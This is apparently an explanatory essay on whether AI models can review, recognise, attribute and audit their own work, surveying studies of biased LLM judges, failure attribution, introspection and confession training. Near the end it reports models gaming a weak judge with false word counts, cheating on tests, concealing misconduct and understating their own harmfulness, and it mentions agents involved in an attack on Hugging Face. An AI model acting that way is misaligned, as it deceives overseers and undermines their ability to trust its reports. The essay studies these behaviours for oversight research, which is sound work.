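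By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Nine models also judged free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A company that bars a model from judging itself may still get a biased judge if it picks a closely related model.

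Later work mostly supports the concern about shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

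For a panel of judges, one can convert the overlap into a number of independent votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so even a unanimous verdict carried the weight of only about 3.5 independent judges. Judges from different families still shared errors, but judges that differed only in the random seed used in training overlapped more, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 against an average of 0.24 between different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges from seven families at about 2.2 votes. These panels judged the quality of answers or the logical relation between sentences, so the numbers may differ for code review.

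### A fresh session or a different reviewer

The simplest remedy is to copy the work into a new session and ask for the review there. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, but note that developers are tempted to continue the old session because a follow-up question is easy to add and reusing the model's earlier computation saves money. A new session should remove most self-attribution bias, since the bias depends heavily on where the work appears. Some researchers worry that copies of a capable model might one day knowingly favour one another, but Khullar and colleagues think this is very unlikely to explain their results.

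A model that isn't lenient toward its own work can still miss errors it lacks the knowledge to catch. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. The same model then reviewed them in either the original session or a new one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one. That difference could easily be chance, and the new session also lacked the original request.

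The records behind this comparison are weak. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not verify the other same-model records. The result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues, who measured how models rate a piece of work rather than how many faults they find in it. It suggests that a company shouldn't expect a new session to uncover many more faults.

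A reviewer from another model family might catch more errors. In the same experiment, one review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer and not from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

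Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, separated these possibilities more clearly by having two models review each other and themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned a final version. The share of solutions that passed hidden tests was as follows:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
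|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so self-review can help. Claude improved GPT-5.5's work more, fixing 26 failed solutions and breaking 5 that had worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Using a different model as the reviewer can't alone explain these results, since both mixed pairs had the same two models. The outcome depended on whether the reviewer was better at the task than the writer.

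Having Claude write the code without a review was the best choice in this experiment. It passed slightly more tests than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44). But short programming puzzles leave out much of what reviewers do in a company, including checking whether a change fits the rest of the system.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested something closer to that. Ten current models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, each reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong because a coding agent had built on a broken assumption, and each of these was paired with a correct one by the same agent. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points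 higher for wrong implementations than for correct ones. The difference would be 100 points for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a coin toss.

These results are far worse than the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues obtained in a fresh conversation. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that their broken patches were unusually easy to tell from working ones. A reader of their post also wondered how informative the ratings were, because other models tended to rate GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The BOBA result applies to reviewers who have the same information as those in the experiment. If the reviewer isn't shown the fact that makes a change wrong, using a fresh session or a different developer's model won't supply it.

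### Paraphrasing and running the code

Another approach is to disguise the author by rewording the work before a model judges it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this on reading-comprehension questions. Replacing a couple of words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong. But when the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. Once the styles matched, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with.

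In most cases, there may be little favouritism for paraphrasing to remove. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the unaltered version of this experiment with their control, and two of the three judges they tested had no bias towards their own answers. Paraphrasing also suits code poorly, because a reworded line may behave differently. To stop a model from going easy on its own patch, a company can get most of the benefit by starting a new session for the review, which doesn't risk changing the code.

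Tests that run the code, such as the simulated timeout, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the patch, so they also avoid much of the overlap in what reviewers miss. In the earlier example, two similar reviewers both missed 24 faults. A third reviewer that missed 80% of those would leave about 19, while tests that caught half would leave 12.

This advantage depends on where the tests come from. If an agent's patch treats every timed-out charge as one that never went through, the agent may also write a test that simulates a timeout in which no money moved and checks that the retry succeeds. The faulty patch will pass that test. The company would do better to have an engineer specify what must never happen, such as two charges for one order, or to take the simulated responses from the card network's records.

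## Can responsibility be assigned if a model does not know what it did?

If the payment agent's double charge gets past every review and test, someone has to find its cause, explain it and refund the customers. Bai and colleagues argue that models' failure to recognise their own work undermines this kind of accountability:

1. Trust depends on accountability, which includes owning one's mistakes as well as one's successes.
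2. Being accountable for an output requires owning it.
3. Owning an output requires recognising it as one's own.
4. Current models don't reliably recognise their own output.

They conclude that nobody can hold these models responsible for what they produce, which leaves people with less reason to trust them.

"Responsible" can mean several things. Tracing responsibility means finding out which system caused an outcome. Answering for an outcome means giving reasons for it, accepting criticism and acting on it. Liability means bearing the blame, the penalty or the cost. In the payment case, the engineer traces the double charge to the agent, the agent answers for it by explaining its change, and the company is liable for the refunds. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a shop can refund a faulty kettle without knowing who assembled it.

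### Where the argument breaks

Step 4 is too broad, because some models can pick their own text out of a pair. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that identifying text is only one part of self-recognition, and that models might do better in interactive settings. Step 3 is a larger problem.

"Recognising" an output can mean identifying it by looking at it, or accepting it as one's own on good evidence. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could identify their outputs by looking at them, but ownership seems to need only acceptance on good evidence. A surgeon may be unable to tell her stitches from a colleague's a year later, but if the hospital's records show that she operated, she can still accept the operation as hers, explain her decisions and change how she works. A better test of ownership would give a model a reliable log of its actions, including a mistake, and check whether it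 accepts the log and corrects the mistake.

Step 2 holds for only one kind of responsibility, which is answering for an act by giving one's reasons for it. Someone who denies having done something can't give their reasons for doing it. Recognition matters less for other kinds of responsibility. Investigators can trace a bridge's collapse to a faulty bolt, even though a bolt can't acknowledge its role, and a court can hold a driver liable for a crash that the driver doesn't remember.

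Even there, self-recognition does less than the argument suggests. If the payment agent recognised its code a week later, it would know that it had written the change but not why, so any explanation would still depend on a record of the original session. Whether the explanation would be truthful is a separate question. Recognition would be most useful where code lacked authorship labels. An agent that had just learned of its timeout mistake could then look for the same mistake in other code it recognised as its own.

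Step 1 extends a claim about human relationships to AI. Bai and colleagues also cite research in which a lack of accountability reduced trust in AI systems, but the accountability people want need not come from the model. Bank customers usually know nothing about the software that moves their money, and may trust the bank because it corrects its errors. The argument does give a good reason not to rely on models' reports of who did what, since those reports are unreliable when a model denies writing its own text or misidentifies itself as another company's model.

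### What a claim of authorship is worth

Suppose four agents each write 100 pieces of a project, and one of them later looks through all 400 without labels. It claims 70% of its own pieces and 20% of the others', which makes 70 correct claims and 60 false ones. When it claims a piece, the probability that it is the author is

$$P(\text{author}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{0.25\times0.70}{0.25\times0.70+0.75\times0.20}\approx0.54$$

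This agent is good at recognising its work, with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single texts in the tests by St. Amand and colleagues. But an overseer who blamed it for every piece it claimed would be wrong nearly half the time, and would miss 30 pieces that it wrote. With ten equal contributors and the same rates of claiming, the probability that a piece it claimed was its own would fall to 28%.

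Asking all four agents would help only a little. If each had the same rates and their errors were independent, then out of every 100 pieces, the true author alone would claim about 36, one wrong agent alone would claim 12, two or more agents would claim 37, and no agent would claim the remaining 15.

If two of the agents are sessions of the same model with the same instructions, writing style can't distinguish them, because both choose their words using the same probabilities. However well the model recognises its own writing, each session would claim the other's work as often as its own. A log that numbers each session can tell them apart.

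### Records from outside the model

An action log lists what each agent did and when, but its entries may leave out important information or rely on what an agent calls itself. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of AI agents that breaks the law while trying to speed up someone's home internet. The log shows that an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude approved the crucial step. The log doesn't connect that name to a person or company, nobody admits to running the agent, and some of the others have already shut down.

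A digital signature makes a record harder to fake. Software computes the signature from the record and a secret key, so anyone can later check that the holder of the key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. But a signature can't show that the record was true or complete when the holder signed it. If several sessions share a key, the signature doesn't show which one acted, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the agent.

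A watermark is part of the text, so it can survive when someone copies the text without its log. One common method makes the model slightly favour words from a secret list, and a detector then checks whether those words appear too often. Rewording the text weakens this pattern. A short change to payment code may also allow too few choices of wording to carry a clear watermark. If every session uses the same list, the watermark identifies the model but not the session.

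*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance an identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. People dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and investigators would know whom to contact after an incident. This works only if operators use the identifiers and other people check them, because an agent with no identifier, or a copied one, would be as hard to trace as before.

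The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them will generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a change to the law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

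A coding agent that edits payment software is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the payment company may have to decide for itself what to record. For high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. A log could meet this requirement and still omit some of what an agent read before it acted.

### A signature planted by design

Developers can also give a model's text a signature that the same model can help detect. In June 2026, *LLM Self-Recognition* described a way to do this by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. The software first creates a random vector $v$, a long list of numbers of which 99.7% are zero. At each step of writing, it adds a multiple of this vector to the activity $A$ in a middle layer:

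$$A\leftarrow A+5v$$

This slightly changes which words the model chooses. When someone feeds the text into an unaltered copy of the model, the copy's internal activity shifts in a similar direction. A small classifier, trained on examples from each signature, can identify which vector shaped the text.

The researchers gave two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B different vectors and had both respond to the same 1,000 prompts. The classifier's F1 score was 99.1% for whole texts. With a model of about one billion parameters, it was around 84%. In a separate test, paraphrasing the texts with software lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. The classifier can therefore use the planted signature to tell apart copies of a model that have no natural difference in style.

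However, the classifier, rather than the model, judges whether the model wrote the text, and someone has to keep a record of which vector belongs to which agent. So the method is closer to a provenance record than to a model recognizing its own work.

The method also has practical limits. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company renting a commercial model usually doesn't have. Attribution gets harder as the number of signatures grows, and an unrelated model identifies them no better than chance. Anyone who learned the vector and the layer could forge the signature. The tests used news articles and answers to questions, so the method might work less well on code, where syntax limits word choice. If each signature belongs to one customer's system, it could also reveal who used the model.

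### Finding the agent at fault

Even a complete record of who did what may not show whose mistake caused a failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. An agent then misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. The agent that delivers that answer may only have repeated what it received.

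Researchers test whether AI can assign fault in such cases automatically. The widely used Who&When collection contains 184 logs of failed runs in which human experts have labelled the agent at fault and the decisive step (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a newer collection in which researchers had inserted the errors. The method estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information properly. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 220 other failures to test how much the completeness of the record matters. Their full records included the instructions and messages each agent received and information about the system's setup.

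| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, 58 natural failures of one system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, 811 runs with inserted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The rows from the two studies aren't directly comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues supplied the right answer to the original task. Their comparison between full and partial records is more informative because it uses the same failures. Leaving out the agents' inputs and the system information nearly halved the share of decisive steps found. A company that saves only what its agents write may lose much of the evidence it needs. But even with full records, the method chose the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.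 Rerunning parts of the system to check its initial answers raised its accuracy only to 33.3%.

The figures for finding the right agent can also overstate how well a method works. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. Knowing the agent might be enough to decide which one to replace, but not to work out what to fix.

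Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "at fault" has no single definition. Suppose one agent writes the code that causes the double charge and another, whose job is to check payment code, approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the writer is at fault because correcting its error would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the mistake was still recoverable until the reviewer missed it. Self-recognition would not settle which agent is at fault, because people using the two definitions would agree on every event in the log but disagree about what each agent was supposed to do.

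Experts also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that tests with a single right answer make models look worse than they are because they penalise reasonable alternatives.

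They instead scored how well a model's ranking of suspicious steps matched the experts' ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. On the set of longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, well above the 0.13 for random guessing but still far from agreement with the experts. Some of the experts' disagreement with each other may also reflect how strict each was, since they received no shared view of what the agents should have done.

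An incident in July 2026 shows how long tracing can take outside a benchmark. OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

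METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It also counted more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. An agent describing its own session could hardly have supplied these counts, so they are good evidence that records of the agents' activity mattered in working out the extent of their involvement. The counts don't show what first led OpenAI to suspect its own agents.

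### From a known cause to someone who is liable

Even when we know which system caused harm, we still have to decide who should bear the blame or the cost. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible for what a machine does. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, it is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for behaviour it couldn't control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

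Neither better self-recognition nor a perfect log would close this gap, because it comes from what people can't control. Even if the payment agent recognised every line it had written, the company that trained it would have no more control over what it wrote.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), deny that the responsibility gap exists. They argue that some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, and that for others, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame because they allowed a machine to pose an unacceptable risk. They see the real problem as a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over its own behaviour than it should.

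This reply works well for the payment company. The company could not have predicted the exact fault, but it let an agent approve its own changes to payment software and could have foreseen that some would be wrong. The reply is less satisfying when many people each take a small and reasonable risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an agent's action may result from a combination of a developer's instructions, a user's request, the model's own output and the effects of tools and other agents. Customers might then want repayment for a harm that was nobody's fault.

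*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility into shares. Each party $p$ involved in building or running the system gets a share $\rho(p,\omega)$ of a harm $\omega$, based on how much it contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. Whatever remains is the institutional share:

$$\rho_{\text{inst}}(\omega)=1-\sum_p\rho(p,\omega)$$

If the payment company is assigned 50% of the responsibility and the agent's developer 30%, the remaining 20% falls to institutions. They bear it if they had the authority and ability to prevent the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes, but failed to. If they did not fail, the gap seems to reappear. The formula also needs a reliable measure of each party's contribution, and the benchmark results suggest this will be hard to get when many agents are involved.

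Company law avoids some of this by making the firm liable as a whole, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests adapting that precedent to groups of AI agents. The payment company can owe refunds whether the writer or the reviewer was at fault. Someone must still establish whom the agents were working for and whether they had authority to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says these questions, among others, should be answered for every act by an agent.

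People may disagree about who is responsible for an agent's action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who prompted the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an agent with no identifiable owner, which might happen if people kept relying on it after its owner had gone.

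Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable won't be enough, because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor every decision their agents make. They propose a new kind of company that people own but AI agents run. It would have its own money and a secure digital certificate for authorising its actions, and a court could make it pay for harm. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have similar goals, since otherwise they would risk losing the company's money. The proposal relies on this untested expectation to make a penalty reach the right agents.

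The identity of AI agents matters for liability under this proposal, but identity here has more to do with their goals than with their ability to recognise their own work. Arbel and colleagues compare the agents to twins who are equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants. If one did something wrong, the other might confess so that the first could carry on. Punishing only the twin who confessed would not deter them, but punishing both could. Similarly, a fine could deter a group of agents that shared goals and money even if none of them could recognise the act that led to it, provided they learned that such acts led to fines.

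## Can a model audit itself?

When the records are incomplete, an investigator may have to rely on a self-audit, which means asking the model to explain its own actions and relying on its answer. The payment company's log might show that the agent merged its change without running the timeout test, but not whether it forgot the test, judged it unnecessary or skipped it to finish sooner. To learn which, the engineer may have to ask the agent.

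A model's report about itself is useful only if three conditions hold. The model must have access to the relevant fact, whether in its context window, its weights or its internal activity. The fact must cause the report, so that a different fact would have led to a different report. And the model must be disposed to disclose the fact.

### How each failure looks to an overseer

Suppose the company has logs, hidden from the agent, of 100 sessions. They show that the agent ran the timeout test in 80 sessions and skipped it in 20. In each session, the engineer asks the agent whether it ran the test.

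An agent without access to whether it ran a test can only guess. If it says yes 80% of the time, it will typically deny running 16 of the 80 tests it ran and claim to have run 16 of the 20 it skipped. An agent whose report isn't caused by whether it ran the test might always say yes, because careful engineers usually do. It would be right 80 times out of 100, more often than the guesser, but the engineer would learn nothing from its answers. An agent that knew which tests it had skipped and hid this would give the same 100 answers.

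The engineer can tell a stock answer from a concealed one only by changing something:

| What is missing | Answers in the 100 sessions | What should improve them |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Errors in both directions | Supplying the missing record |
| A causal link | The same answer whatever happened | Training or prompting the model to use what it has |
| Willingness | Omissions denied, the rest correct | Making it costless to admit an omission |

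A model can fail in more than one of these ways at once, so an improvement after one change doesn't show that the other conditions hold.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has special access to facts about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all now several generations old. They asked each model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for the next country in a list, the model had to predict the second letter of its answer. They then gave the model the prompt alone in a separate session and compared its answer with the prediction.

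Without training, the models did about as well at predicting their own behaviour as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, but Llama still predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions followed the new behaviour, even though the new training contained no examples of self-prediction.

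The advantage could also come from similarity. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, with no further advantage when models predict themselves. Since Llama is most similar to itself, it may be working out what a system like it would say, without examining its own workings. That could help an engineer predict what the agent would do with a new kind of charge, but it is much less useful for finding out what the agent did last week and why.

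Self-prediction was also limited to short answers. Models struggled to predict features of longer outputs such as stories, and even the trained GPT-4o had trouble predicting the third word of its output. Learning to predict themselves didn't help models with related tasks, such as coordinating with their own copies. Binder and colleagues did not let the models reason before predicting, so newer reasoning models may do better. But a coding session can involve hundreds of steps, so it is more like the tasks where self-prediction failed.

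### Planting a state and asking about it

A report about an internal state is hard to check because nobody knows what the state was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the state himself.

He first asked a model to talk about a word, such as "poetry", and recorded its internal activity just before it replied. Subtracting the average activity for other words left a pattern that represented poetry. He then told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activity as it answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought and identified the right concept before mentioning the word in any other way, because otherwise it might have noticed the word in its own output. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model denied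 noticing anything, used the word by accident, and only then reported it.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best in the study. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one. The planted patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its success.

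The result depended heavily on training and wording. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often reported a planted concept when there was none, and models without chat training reported one no more often when it was there than when it wasn't. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

If a model detects only 20% of planted thoughts, its denials are nearly useless as evidence. Suppose one session in 100 contains a planted thought. When the model reports nothing, the probability that nothing is there rises only from 99% to 99.2%. A positive report could be much more informative, but that depends on the false-report rate, which 100 trials are too few to estimate precisely. Zero false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, at which only about 6% of positive reports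 would be correct. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 67% would be correct.

Lindsey also tested whether models can distinguish what they meant to say from words they were forced to say. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the reply an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. Planting the pattern for a different word had less effect, and planting the pattern for "bread" only after the forced reply did not make the model more likely to accept it.

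The model therefore seems to check a word against its earlier internal activity, not only against how natural the word looks in the text. This form of self-recognition doesn't depend on style. The result also shows that a report can be caused by an internal state and still be wrong. The models that accepted "bread" made up reasons for having thought of it. A coding agent might likewise invent a reason for a line it really had written.

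Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to thoughts planted about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but the forced-word test worked best at a layer just past halfway. The two abilities probably use different mechanisms, so an overseer can't assume a model that passes one introspection test will pass another.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Critics question how much the models know about the states they report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separately scores whether a model notices something and whether it names the right concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises the criticism that models notice something unusual has happened but can't reliably say what, and often guess common words. One of Lindsey's own results fits this. When he planted random patterns at high strength, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought, but the words it named had no discernible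 pattern.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the models can detect the states planted in them, but asks whether they represent those states or merely react to an irregularity. A driver may feel a car pull to one side without knowing that a tyre is losing air. A model's reaction could still usefully alert an overseer to a problem, but it wouldn't explain the problem.

Smaller models may not be able to detect planted concepts at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) planted concepts in small models and also asked them questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It concludes that the planting made these models more inclined to say yes in general, but no better at detecting a planted concept.

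Other models detect more than their answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of about 32 billion parameters. The model's answers normally denied that a concept had been planted, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. With a document in its context arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

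The information was present in the model but didn't reach its reports, so an overseer who heard only the denials would have wrongly concluded that the model had no access to it. The model could also partly identify the concepts. Perfect identification among the nine concepts would carry $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits of information. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the maximum. A model that detected only an unspecified irregularity could not have done this well, but the identification was still too weak to rely on.

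Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites another Qwen model of this size that, after fine-tuning, detected 95.5% of planted patterns with no false reports. It objects that such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. An overseer could still use an installed ability if it worked for the facts that matter, such as skipped tests and hidden aims, but detecting planted patterns doesn't show that a model can report those. The training may also have a drawback, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes research in which training a model to detect planted patterns made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

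### What a model reports about its own character

A company may want to know what a model is inclined to do as well as what it did. Emergent misalignment offers a way to test a model's reports about its own inclinations, because researchers can make a model harmful, undo most of the damage, and ask the model to describe itself at each stage. In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff did this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*.

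They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and later on correct answers or secure code. They measured harmfulness by the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative questions. For the self-assessments, the models had to place themselves between opposites such as "harmless" and "harmful". One method asked for the answer indirectly: the model had to reply to an unrelated question in one language if one trait applied to it and in another language if the opposite did. On both measures, 0 is the aligned end of the scale and 1 the misaligned end:

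| Training | Harmfulness | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to 0 on both. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking the model.

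But after retraining on correct trivia, the models' self-assessments improved much more than their behaviour did. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which described themselves as largely reformed while still giving many harmful answers. The self-reports were therefore too favourable just after an attempted repair, when a developer would especially want to know whether it had worked.

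The April study by Weckauff and colleagues limits this result further, because their harmful Qwen models called themselves misaligned after three of the six kinds of training but aligned after the other three: insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same split, though less sharply. So an overseer can't use a high correlation across one set of models to decide whether to believe a particular model, especially without knowing which training data made it harmful.

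The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen models that chose the aligned description rated their misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.04 before the harmful training. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36, which is in the same range. A score can rise enough to produce a good correlation and still be closer to the aligned end of the scale. An overseer who compared a model's scores before and after training might therefore see a warning sign, but one who only asked the model whether it was aligned would be told that it was.

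The insecure-code model's self-report is also partly defensible. For 65% of the questions, at least one of its ten answers was harmful, but a model that answered harmfully only 10% of the time would produce that figure, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, and could accurately describe itself as mostly harmless. This doesn't explain the self-reports of the models trained on security and legal advice, which gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of the questions. For the models that called themselves misaligned, the figure was between 87% and 93%.

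Even the accurate reports may not have been caused by the behaviour they described. A model that has learned to play a malicious character can call itself misaligned because that character would, without examining anything it has done. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions in a model's internal activity linked to harmful behaviour were almost unrelated to those linked to self-assessment. Training a model to claim consciousness before the harmful training raised its self-assessed misalignment but hardly changed its behaviour. If something other than behaviour can affect the reports, their agreement with behaviour is weak evidence of introspection.

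The models were also poor at identifying particular answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% if it was harmful. An investigator who relied on this model to identify its own harmful answers would miss most of them.

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond models deliberately given harmful training. It compared models' predictions of their own behavior, based on abstract descriptions of situations, with their actual behavior. The average correlation was 0.04 when models were asked directly, 0.22 when they had to choose between two situations, and 0.16 when they were asked about AI assistants in general. Much of what a model could report was therefore general knowledge about AI assistants.

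The models in that study also understated how often they would behave harmfully. They did so much less when asked about AI assistants in general instead of themselves, which suggests that a tendency to avoid self-incriminating answers was part of the problem. But even then, their reports correlated only weakly with their behaviour, so more candid answers alone would not have made the reports useful.

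### Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct

Confession training is meant to remove that reluctance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which Joglekar and colleagues developed. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, including goals the request only implied, then states whether the answer achieved each one and where the model was unsure.

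Ordinary training rewards the answer. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. So a model that cheated on a programming test can keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting it cheated.

A model can fool the confession judge, but honesty may still earn it more reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a judge accepts false confessions half the time, honesty earns more whenever the judge accepts true ones more than half the time. They expect the judge to do so because a model that cheated on a test can easily show how, and one specific admission is easier to verify than a claim that nothing went wrong.

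OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

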